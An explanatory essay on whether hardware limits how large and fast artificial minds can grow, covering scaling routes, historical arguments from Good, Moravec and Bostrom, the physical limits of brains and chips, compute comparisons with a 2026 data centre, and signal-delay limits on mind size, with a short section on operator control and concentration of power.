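# Whether hardware limits the size of artificial minds, and who would control very large ones

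## What does it mean for a mind to be limited by its hardware?

The study of hardware limits on artificial minds concerns how large, fast and capable an AI system can become with the chips, memory, wiring and electric power it runs on. An artificial mind here means an AI system considered as a thinker, whether or not it is conscious. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, but engineers can give an AI system more chips, run it faster, copy it, or link it with other systems. Mathematicians, roboticists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how far this could go. The argument is also political, because very large systems cost a great deal of money, which raises the questions of who would own them and whether the owners could make them obey.

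### Networks, training and agents

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are long calculations arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers stored in the network, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to the sums and passes the new list on. The stored numbers are called parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. In a language model, the input numbers represent words and fragments of words, and the output numbers are probabilities for the next fragment.

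Training sets the parameters. The developer's computers run a passage of text through the network, compare its prediction with the fragment that came next, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this over trillions of fragments. Later stages of training reward the model for answers that people or automatic checks judge to be good. Inference means running the finished model with its parameters fixed. The model produces its output one fragment at a time, adding each one to the input for the next.

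An agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps and can use tools. A program around the model carries out its requests, such as searching the web or running code, returns the results as new input, and runs the model again until the task is finished. Several agents that exchange messages or share files while working on one task form a composite system.

Training a model takes vastly more computation than using it once, but the developer doesn't have to repeat the training for each user. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) anticipated this in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, arguing that each animal has to learn for itself, whereas a manufacturer can train a program on a very big computer and then copy the result into any number of smaller machines.

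### What the hardware supplies

A neural network depends on its hardware for arithmetic, memory, communication and energy. Engineers count arithmetic in FLOPs (single operations on decimal numbers) and often measure computing capacity against the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 FLOPs per second. Memory holds the parameters and the text being processed. Communication moves data between memory and the arithmetic circuits, between chips, and between buildings. A connection's bandwidth is the amount of data it carries per second, and its latency is the delay before a signal arrives. All of this uses energy, which turns into heat that cooling systems must remove.

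Which of these runs out first depends on the job. A model with 100 billion parameters that uses all of them for each fragment of text needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per fragment, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A single H100 could do that arithmetic in a fifth of a millisecond. But at two bytes per parameter the model fills 200 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the operator needs three chips to hold it. Each chip reads about 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, so the three together need about 20 milliseconds to read all the parameters once, roughly 300 times as long as they need for the arithmetic. With one user, the arithmetic circuits are therefore idle nearly all the time. Operators can raise total output by handling many requests together, so that one reading of the parameters serves them all, but this doesn't make any single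 answer arrive sooner.

Earlier writers did not expect this imbalance. Moravec reported that, throughout their history, computers had had about one byte of memory for each instruction they could execute per second. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) relied on the same pattern to conclude that speed was the hardware quantity to watch. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, an H100 has less than a ten-thousandth of the memory that the old ratio implies. A forecast based only on arithmetic speed can therefore be badly wrong about what a machine will do.

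### Four ways to grow

A developer can enlarge the model itself by adding parameters. Memory has to grow in proportion, each piece of output usually takes more arithmetic, and training becomes more expensive. Researchers have to measure whether the bigger model is also better, and the regular patterns they have found in these measurements are called scaling laws.

The developer can instead leave the model as it is and have it think more, or faster, about each problem. Thinking more means producing more intermediate steps before the answer, such as drafts, checks and abandoned attempts. This takes more chip time, and the user has to wait longer. Thinking faster means getting through the same steps in less time, which is harder to achieve because each step depends on the one before. Adding chips helps only until communication between them takes as much time as they save.

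Copying a trained mind is easy by comparison, because each new copy needs only the chips to run it. A thousand copies can help a thousand people at once, but none is cleverer than the original, and a job that takes the original a week will take each copy a week too.

Joining the copies into a composite system can shorten that week if the job divides into parts, but the copies then spend some of their working time communicating and organising. Developers can combine all of these methods, so it is hard to tell from a headline about a "bigger" system what has grown.

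### From Good to Bostrom

The British mathematician I. J. Good considered several of these routes long before anyone could try them. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected intelligent machines to communicate so as to act as one, giving them an advantage over human committees, which rely on speech. If the links were tight enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He also suggested that a machine too selfish to design its own replacement could improve itself by becoming larger.

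Three years later, Good (1965) made the better-known argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

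The argument assumes that each improvement makes the next one possible, for many rounds, without requiring too many resources. The definition doesn't guarantee this. If every round is harder than the last, the process may become very slow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes modern versions of the argument on roughly this point, saying they rely on implausible assumptions about growth.

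Good reasoned that electronic parts would run perhaps a million times faster than neurons, but that the brain does so much in parallel that a rival machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too. He guessed that it would contain a very large artificial neural network, a prediction that has held up well. He also thought such a machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, but it didn't. He thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the cost would probably make it ultraintelligent, though he gave no calculation for this.

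Moravec tried to replace guesses of this kind with an estimate. He worked out how much computing a machine needs to do the job of the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and scaled the result up to the whole brain. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec (2004) recalled that dispute in *Robot Predictions Evolution* and admitted that his own estimate had risen a hundredfold between the 1970s and the 1990s.

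A mind is limited by its hardware if adding more hardware, while changing the software only as needed to use it, would let the mind do something it can't do now. This definition draws on the disagreement between Moravec and McCarthy. Moravec pointed out that the computers available to AI researchers stayed near one million instructions per second for decades, then became about a hundred times faster in the early 1990s, and robots began to drive long distances. This suggests that hardware had been the limit, but over the same years, programs that learned from examples replaced hand-written ones. Learning needs a lot of computing, so the history doesn't show that hardware alone was responsible.

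Bostrom adopted the hardware estimates and worked on the definition of superintelligence. In 1998 he defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". This excluded companies and the scientific community, which do things that no individual can but are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. He used "weak superintelligence" for a mind that had roughly human abilities but ran much faster.

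Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing thinking system. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Quality superintelligence* defines the third form as a mind at least as fast as a human's and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom compares this difference in intelligence to the gap between humans and other animals.

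These forms are defined by what a system can do, so they correspond only loosely to the four ways its builders can grow it. Faster thinking leads towards speed superintelligence, but longer thinking doesn't, because it makes the user wait. Separate copies form a collective superintelligence only if they work together and their joint performance meets Bostrom's very high standard. More parameters may raise quality, but the definition doesn't imply that they will.

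Speed is the easiest form to picture. The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's calculation that a mind running a million times faster than a human one could do a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) objected that raw speed is hard to connect with any gain in intelligence. He argued that recognising patterns depends on efficient retrieval from a large memory, and that engineers can always get more speed from parallel machines. His objection is a good one against inferring quality from speed, but it is weaker against speed superintelligence, which requires only human abilities at a higher rate. Parallel machines also can't always provide more speed, because they can't speed up a chain of steps in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

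Katja Grace compares speeding up one person with adding more people in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side would be only a bit quicker than one. Bostrom argued that the forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", the tasks each can do straight away, but have the same "indirect reach", since any of them could eventually create the others.

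### A limit somewhere and a limit near human level

Few dispute that physics sets some upper limit on minds. In 1998 Bostrom cited the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a given volume can contain with a given amount of energy. He added that a civilisation can't spread faster than light, so its territory grows at most with the cube of time, and exponential growth in computing must end unless new physics is discovered. The physicist Seth Lloyd derived a maximum speed for any computer in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, but warned that engineers may never reach it. Sandberg (2018) judged in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that computing was still far from the physical limits on processing speed.

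Even if hardware limits minds, the limit need not lie near human level, though people often move from the first claim to the second. Anyone who makes the second claim needs to explain why the ceiling would sit just above the cleverest humans. In a note to his 1962 essay, Good considered the possibility that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons, real or artificial, might run into insuperable problems of organisation, just as firms and countries can grow too large. That would limit machines too. But he preferred other explanations for why people are not much more intelligent. Neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and a bigger head would make a human top-heavy, a constraint that doesn't apply to a data centre. Good thought such a ceiling for machines was unlikely, though he had no experimental evidence.

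Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that intelligence is not a single quantity and that AI can hit bottlenecks, but they deny that this sets a limit near the human range. In another supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they note that transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. They calculate that even if the work of one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

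The calculation covers transmitting a spike but not computing whether to fire, which the two writers only expect to take no more than about a thousand sequential steps. It also assumes that the right circuits have already been built and never have to wait for data from distant memory. So it is decent evidence that physics permits much faster minds, but weak evidence about what anyone can build. Heat, delay or cost could stop engineers long before they reach the limits set by physics, and these practical limits have to be worked out case by case.

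### Two meanings of control

In his 1965 paper, Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is control by the operator, the ability of those who run an AI system to direct, correct and stop it. In 1962 he had made a proposal about who the operators should be. He wanted there to be, sooner or later, only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because he feared that rival machines would come into conflict. Concentration of control occurs when very few people or bodies decide what the most capable systems do.

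Later writers have drawn similar distinctions. According to Grace's summary *Superintelligence 13*, Bostrom separates the old problem of getting an employee to carry out a sponsor's wishes from the new problem of getting an AI to carry out its developer's. The economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Avital Balwit use "direct alignment" for whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals and "social alignment" for how it affects everyone else. A trading program that makes its owner rich by destabilising a market would be directly but not socially aligned.

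Making an AI system easier to control can worsen the problem of concentrated power. The more reliably a system follows instructions, the more useful it is to whoever runs it, so if only a few organisations can afford the hardware, better control gives them more power. If the operators cannot control the system at all, their number matters much less.

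## What limits the human brain, and do the same limits apply to machines?

In 1962, Good guessed that neurons could hardly get smaller and heads could hardly get bigger, but he had few numbers to go on. Neuroscientists have since supplied many. The science journalist Douglas Fox collected them in *The Limits of Intelligence* and later updated the account in *The Physical Limits to Genius*, both for Scientific American. Most of the limits come from the brain's materials or from the way animals grow, so a machine may escape one and still run into another.

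### Energy and heat

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Suzana Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared six species, from mouse to human, and found that a neuron uses about the same amount of energy in each. Glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 per cent across species whose neuron counts varied 1,200-fold. A billion neurons need about 6 kilocalories a day, so the 86 billion in a human brain need about 516, equivalent to a steady 25 watts. Other estimates are a little lower, and 20 watts is the usual round figure.

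An animal with more neurons has to spend more time looking for food. According to Fox's update in Scientific American, the other great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons and may have to forage for up to eight hours a day. Herculano-Houzel believes that human ancestors could feed more neurons only because they learned to cook, which releases more calories from the same food. A later survey by her group, *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, supports part of this account, though the link with cooking is harder to test. It reports that the human brain has the mass and proportions expected of a primate with that many neurons, and that only the number of neurons stands out.

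A machine's operators buy its energy, and doubling the supply roughly doubles the bill. Energy becomes a physical limit only when the local grid or power plant can't deliver more, which happens at hundreds of megawatts, compared with tens of watts for the human brain.

All this energy ends up as heat. In *Evolution of the human brain*, the neuroscientist Michel Hofman (2014) puts the brain's output at 15 watts in a well-insulated space of about 1,500 cubic centimetres. Blood carries the heat away. He cites calculations that heat and energy supply alone would let the brain grow to at least ten times its present size. Heat is a more immediate problem for chips, since an H100 can give off 700 watts from a few square centimetres of silicon. Engineers cool chips by pumping air or liquid past them and by spacing them out, though wider spacing lengthens the connections.

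### Wiring and conduction speed

Connections are probably a more serious obstacle to bigger brains than energy. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* notes that each connection uses energy, takes up space, introduces delay, and needs some mechanism to guide it to the right place as the brain develops. If each of U units had its own link to every other, there would be U(U − 1) links, so ten times as many units would need about a hundred times as many links. Brains avoid this by connecting each unit to only a small fraction of the others. Hofman estimates that each module of the human cortex connects to about a thousand others, enough for a signal to get from one module to another in about two steps.

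Wiring takes up a greater share of larger brains. White matter, which consists mostly of long insulated nerve fibres, fills 9 per cent of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35 per cent of a human brain. Hofman's model predicts that white matter would fill about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, roughly twice the human size.

Longer fibres, or axons, also mean longer delays. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but Fox reports in Scientific American that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by only about 40 per cent. Thicker axons also push the rest of the brain further apart, which adds to the distance that the extra speed was meant to offset.

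Hofman used these trends to estimate the size beyond which a larger brain would stop adding capacity. As a primate brain gets larger, the cortex and its wiring take up more of it. The space left for other parts, such as the cerebellum and brain stem, peaks when the whole brain is about 3,500 cubic centimetres and falls to zero at about 8,750. He treats the peak, at two to three times the human size, as the point of maximum processing capacity. But the volume of the brain stem and cerebellum does not measure thinking, and the projection goes far beyond any living primate while assuming an unchanged design. Another model he cites, which balances connections against conduction speed, puts the best size at about twice the present one and the capacity of today's human brain only 20 to 30 per cent below that optimum. The exact numbers are unreliable, but both models imply that a much larger brain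 of the same design would gain little. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist whom Fox interviewed, also expects diminishing returns but doubts that there is a hard limit.

Machines face the wiring problem too. Chips use much of their area and energy to move data. Engineers avoid linking every part to every other, and brains also evolved without full connectivity. Signals can travel much faster in machines, however. The fastest axons take 1 to 5 milliseconds to carry a signal across the cortex, and in that time light in a glass fibre travels 200 to 1,000 kilometres. But a chip also completes more than a million clock cycles in a millisecond, so a delay that is trivial for a brain can be very long for a machine.

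### Noise and birth

Smaller neurons packed closer together would shorten the brain's connections, but noise limits how small neurons can be. A neuron produces its signals with ion channels, protein valves so small that ordinary heat can flip them open or shut. The signal is reliable only when many channels act together, and a thinner axon has room for fewer. Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to be useful at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already fire by accident about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would do so more than a hundred times a second.

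Transistors have a similar weakness. Fox warned that in a transistor smaller than about 10 nanometres, the presence or absence of a single boron atom could make it unpredictable. But engineers can change the shape and materials of a transistor, whereas evolution has to modify animals that already exist. Digital circuits also restore each signal to a clean 0 or 1, which stops small errors from building up. Noise therefore limits how small a transistor can be and how little energy it can use, but it hardly affects how many transistors a machine can contain.

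Hofman doubts that the birth canal, perhaps the best-known limit on human head size, matters much, because a brain can do more of its growing after birth. Machines have no equivalent limit. Builders can extend a data centre while it is running, although developers normally choose a model's size before training it.

### Do people with bigger brains score higher?

Even if a larger brain could exist, it might not think better, because brain size is a poor guide to intelligence across species. A cow's brain is more than a hundred times the size of a mouse's, yet according to Fox, the cow is no smarter. One reason is that in most mammals, neurons get bigger as the brain does, while in primates they mostly stay small. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain would weigh about 45 kilograms.

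*Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues, 2015) pooled 88 studies covering 8,036 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation averaged 0.30 in published results but 0.17 in unpublished ones, which suggests that journals favoured stronger findings.

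Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, avoided that problem by registering their analysis in advance. Using brain scans of 13,608 British adults, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and scores on a reasoning test, after adjusting for sex, age, height and ancestry. The test was crude, with 13 questions in two minutes, and correcting for its unreliability raises the correlation to about 0.25. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, pooled data on more than 26,000 people and again found a correlation of 0.24. Their estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on how they analysed the data.

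The relationship is real but small. In the British sample, brain volume accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in scores. An extra 100 cubic centimetres went with a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, or about two IQ points. The data don't justify extending that line to a brain of twice the normal size, where it would predict about 30 extra points. Nave and colleagues saw the relationship weaken or vanish at the extremes. They also could not rule out that mental activity enlarges the brain, or that something else, such as better schooling or health care, goes with both larger brains and higher scores. The University of Vienna's *Larger brains do not lead to high IQs*, an announcement of the 2015 results, notes that people with abnormally enlarged brains typically score below average, and that men and women do equally well overall although men have larger brains.

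The 2 per cent figure doesn't show that brain size is unimportant. People in the British sample typically differed from the average by only about 140 cubic centimetres, roughly a tenth of a brain, so other differences could easily have mattered more. A tenfold increase in size might have an enormous effect or none. Nobody can test this in people, but developers can train the same kind of neural network at many sizes and compare the results.

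### Copying and shared learning

Machines can also do things that brains can't do at any size. Kaj Sotala's 2012 paper *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* lists copying and the transfer of skills among them. Anyone with a neural network's parameter file can copy the network exactly. A brain's closest equivalent to parameters is the strengths of its synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to one another. No one can read out all of these strengths, and they would be useless in another person's brain because its connections are different.

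Copies can pool their learning as well. During training, a developer can run thousands of identical copies of a model on different passages of text. Each copy calculates how to shift every parameter to reduce its own errors. The computers then average these shifts and apply the result to every copy, so the copies stay identical and each benefits from text the others have read. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since 2023 that this makes digital systems far better than people at sharing knowledge. In a model with 100 billion parameters, one set of shifts at two bytes each comes to 200 gigabytes. Speech conveys about 40 bits per second, so speaking that much data would take more than a thousand years.

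That comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because many of those bits are redundant, while a short sentence can draw on everything the speaker and listener already know. This kind of sharing also normally happens only in training. Copies in everyday use have fixed parameters, so information from one copy's conversation doesn't reach the others unless the developer trains on it or the copies exchange notes, much as people do. Copies also have the same blind spots, so they may all miss the same mistake.

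### How much computing does a brain do?

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, compares brains and machines in FLOP per second. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second would be enough, with the right software, to do any mental task a brain can do. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 per cent.

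His main method counts the signals between neurons. In the accompanying summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he starts from 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and assumes that each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals across synapses per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal, for a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Modelling when each of about 10^11 neurons fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second per neuron, which gives the same total range. He assumes that learning and the brain's slower chemical signals would not add much more, though neuroscientists know too little about either to be sure.

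Carlsmith compared this result with three other approaches:

- Scaling up from a part of the brain that computers can imitate gives very mixed answers. Moravec's figure for the retina implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain, but the retina does more than Moravec assumed, and newer neural-network models of it imply 10^16 to 10^20. Image-recognition networks, set against the visual cortex, imply about 10^13 to 3 × 10^17.
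- Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. An ideal computer running on 20 watts could therefore do at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP per second. The brain may not work by anything resembling a FLOP, so this is not a strict ceiling on what matching it would take.
- Communication offers another comparison. The researchers behind AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* estimated how many signals the brain sends along its connections and found it somewhere between level with Sequoia, then the best supercomputer on this measure, and thirty times ahead. At the ratio of communication to arithmetic usual in supercomputers, this approach gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second.

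Most of these ranges overlap, but each depends on rough guesses, and Carlsmith warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards lower figures. He was also estimating how much computing power would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. He likens the exercise to studying an old steel bridge to find out whether you have enough bricks to build a new one.

### Comparing a data centre with brains

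Carlsmith's central figure for the brain is 10^15 FLOP per second, which is about what a single H100 does. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, has roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP per second. That matches the arithmetic of 1.5 million brains at the central figure, and anywhere from 15,000 to 150 million brains over Carlsmith's full range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

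The research group Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, estimated the power of the site's computing equipment at 946 megawatts, enough to run about 47 million brains at 20 watts each. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, the central estimate, the data centre uses about 630 watts to do one brain's worth of arithmetic, some 30 times what the brain uses. That rises to 63 kilowatts if the brain performs 10^17, and falls to about 6 watts if it performs only 10^13, in which case the machine is already more efficient than the brain.

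A brain supplies memory and bandwidth as well as arithmetic. Hofman's article puts the brain's storage capacity at 1.25 terabytes, which would fill 16 H100s. If each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses needs a byte, the total is 100 to 1,000 terabytes, which would need at least 1,250 H100s. *The Dimensionality Gap* (2026), a paper on the hardware needed to imitate a brain, estimates memory traffic at about 4,800 terabytes per second by multiplying 86 billion neurons by 7,000 connections each, one firing per second and 8 bytes per update. The estimate falls to 480 terabytes per second if neurons fire only once every ten seconds. The table assumes that every H100-equivalent has the memory and bandwidth of an H100.

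| Resource | One brain | Colossus 2 | Brains' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 946 megawatts | 47 million |
| Arithmetic | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second | 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP per second | 15,000 to 150 million |
| Memory | 1.25 to 1,000 terabytes | 120,000 terabytes | 120 to 96,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 480 to 4,800 terabytes per second | 5 million terabytes per second | 1,000 to 10,000 |

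Even a machine that matched a brain on every row would have no abilities without the right software. A neural network gets its software through training, which requires suitable data as well as computing. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but needed about 10^19, a billion times as many, to learn how. A computer can therefore be fast enough to run a mind that nobody yet knows how to train. A computer slower than the brain might also be enough, since a better design than the brain's might do the same work with less arithmetic.

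### Are present chips the wrong shape?

*The Dimensionality Gap* argues that current processors are poorly suited to brain-like connections. Neurons connect in three dimensions, while a chip's circuits lie on a nearly flat surface. If you cut a three-dimensional network of N units in half, the number of connections that can cross the cut grows as N^(2/3). For a flat network it grows only as N^(1/2), which is slower by a factor of N^(1/6). The paper also says that a brain's memory traffic is 1,400 times what an H100 can handle, and that imitating a brain in silicon would take 60 kilowatts to 6 megawatts.

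The paper's geometric argument is sound, but its numbers are wrong. It uses 660 for N^(1/6), which is about 66 for 86 billion neurons. It also calculates the extra traffic for the whole network, then counts it again for each of some ten billion neurons. Its energy figure assumes that an H100 performs 10^13 operations per second, about a hundredth of the real speed. Correcting that lowers the range to between 600 watts and 60 kilowatts. Actual power use could well be higher, because an H100 reaches full speed only on large, regular blocks of multiplication, and signals between neurons are scattered and irregular.

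The bandwidth argument compares a whole brain with one chip. About 1,400 H100s could carry the brain's traffic if they ran at full speed. Scattered memory access might cut their speed to between 1 and 10 per cent of that, raising the number needed to between 14,000 and 140,000. The paper concedes that 10,000 to a million chips could do the job by brute force, but calls this impractical. Colossus 2 is already bigger than that, though it would make little sense to spend so much on imitating one or a few brains.

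The argument applies only to imitating a brain neuron by neuron, and the paper leaves open whether other kinds of AI need brain-like hardware. Language models don't seem to need it. Their designers built them from the large, regular multiplications that chips do well, and they have become highly capable without copying the brain's connections. The objection still applies to them only in that moving data takes time and energy. A synapse both stores information and helps process it, whereas a chip has to fetch a model's parameters from memory, and if the model is too large for one chip, the chips also have to send each other intermediate results. The more chips a model occupies, the further some of that data has to travel.

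## How large can one mind grow before distance divides it into several?

Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and no signal can travel faster. In a wide enough machine, each part finishes many steps of work before a signal from the far side reaches it. Physics also sets a minimum energy for computing and a maximum speed. Engineers are so far from some of these limits that they can mostly ignore them, but heat and signal delay already constrain the design of every large computer.

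### Energy and speed

Erasing a bit of information always produces some heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum as kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Under the basic laws of physics, two different states of the world never become the same state, so when a circuit resets a bit to 0, some trace of the old value must survive elsewhere, in the random motion of molecules that we call heat.

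An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP, enough to erase 240 million bits at Landauer's minimum. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, points out that this minimum is a hundred times lower at 3 kelvin, the temperature of deep space, than at room temperature. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can perform any computation without erasing bits by using only reversible operations, which keep enough information to run backwards. Such a machine would still have to erase its errors, including those caused by cosmic rays.

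Other limits concern speed. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann argued that a kilogram of matter can process at most c²/h bits per second, about 1.4 × 10^50, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. Lloyd reports in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that critics found faults in this kind of argument, including a misreading of the uncertainty principle for energy and time. He instead used a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which states that a system with average energy E needs at least h/4E seconds to change into a clearly different state, so it can take at most 4E/h steps per second. A kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the energy among more circuits doesn't raise the total, because each circuit then runs more slowly.

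A computer at this limit would have to turn its whole mass into energy. Lloyd's one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" stores about 2 × 10^31 bits in a litre of radiation at almost 600 million kelvin. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the sun. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* lowers the speed limit by a factor of a thousand for parallel computing and a billion for serial computing, but no machine is close enough for the difference to matter.

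Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit on each atomic nucleus. At 10^15 operations per bit per second, it would perform about 10^40 operations per second. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Heat would therefore stop the machine long before it reached that speed.

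### Heat and size

Heat also limits how big a computer can be. A ball of computing material produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. If each cubic metre gives off P watts and the surface radiates into empty space at temperature T, heat production and heat loss balance when

P × (4/3)πR³ = σT⁴ × 4πR²,

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. The largest possible radius is therefore R = 3σT⁴/P.

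Sandberg works through some cases in a blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* (a Jupiter brain is an imaginary computer the size of a planet). He sets the temperature at 3,600 kelvin, above which molecular matter melts. A solid ball that gives off as much heat as a modern processor, 100 watts per cubic centimetre, could have a radius of at most 29 centimetres. At the human brain's much lower heat output, the limit rises to 2 kilometres. However, no known processor works at 3,600 kelvin, and the maximum radius is proportional to the fourth power of the temperature. At body temperature, the 2-kilometre limit falls to 11 centimetres.

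Pumping coolant through the ball allows it to be larger, but the pipes take up room. In Sandberg's model, the share of the volume left for computing falls in inverse proportion to the radius as the ball gets very large. Running the circuits more slowly helps more. If they are reversible, cutting their speed to 3 per cent can cut the heat to a thousandth, which in his example lets the radius grow from 470 metres to 470 kilometres. The larger machine does about 30 million times as much computing in total, although each part is slow. Nobody has built reversible circuits on anything like this scale, so the figures show only the direction of the trade-off. Sandberg concludes that planet-sized systems would have to use reversible computing or consist mostly of storage, since "processors by their nature tend to be hot and small".

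### The delay limit

The same post derives a size limit from signal delay. In a ball of radius R, light takes 2R/c to travel between the two points furthest apart. If the signal has to arrive within one processing step of length t, R must be less than ct/2. If a request and its reply must both fit within one step, the signal makes the journey twice and the limit falls to ct/4.

For a step of 10 milliseconds, the radius can be up to 300,000 kilometres per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2, or 1,500 kilometres, a little less than the Moon's radius. For a step of one nanosecond, it can be at most 15 centimetres.

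| Time per step | Largest radius (ct/2) | What works at about this speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 15,000 km | A human mind acting as a whole |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | A neuron firing 100 times a second |
| 10 microseconds | 1.5 km | A mind 10,000 times faster than a human one |
| 0.1 microseconds | 15 m | A mind a million times faster than a human one |
| 1 nanosecond | 15 cm | One cycle of a 1-gigahertz chip |

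These radii assume that signals travel in straight lines at the speed of light. Glass fibre carries them at about two-thirds of that speed, which cuts every radius by a third. However, the formula uses the distance between the two points farthest apart. The average distance between two random points in a ball is only slightly more than R, so a system that can tolerate a few late signals could be nearly twice as wide.

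The faster a mind runs, therefore, the smaller it must be to act as a unit at every step. Making each step ten times shorter cuts the maximum radius tenfold and the volume a thousandfold. If the components stay the same size, only a thousandth as many fit, each working ten times as fast, so the whole machine does a hundredth as much work per second. A mind a million times faster than a human one would have to fit inside a ball 30 metres across. If half of it were in London and half in New York, a signal would take about 56 milliseconds to make the round trip through fibre, equivalent to a 15-hour delay for a human mind.

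The largest radius depends on what counts as a step, which the formula doesn't define. Suppose a language model takes 20 milliseconds to produce each fragment of text and has 100 layers. If a step is one fragment, the largest radius is 3,000 kilometres. If it is one layer, the radius is 30 kilometres, and if it is one cycle of the chip's clock, less than 15 centimetres. A step should be the time each part can usefully work before it needs results from the others, which varies with the software. A model that needs to exchange results only once per layer can spread over a large site, though switches and queues there usually add more delay than the distance does.

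Shrinking a machine does not always make it more unified. Lloyd's ultimate laptop is about 10 centimetres across, yet each of its bits could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed it. He finds that a computer would have to be compressed into a black hole before every bit could affect every other in about the time one operation takes. A one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds.

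### Fast parts inside a slow whole

The human brain already faces signal delays on a small scale, yet people still experience themselves as one mind. Sandberg measures the delay with the ratio S = length ÷ (signal speed × time per step). For a brain 0.1 metres long, with signals at 100 metres per second and steps of a millisecond, S is about 1. But the mind as a whole acts over hundreds of milliseconds. Local circuits do most of the fast work on their own, and slower processes that span the brain intervene to direct them.

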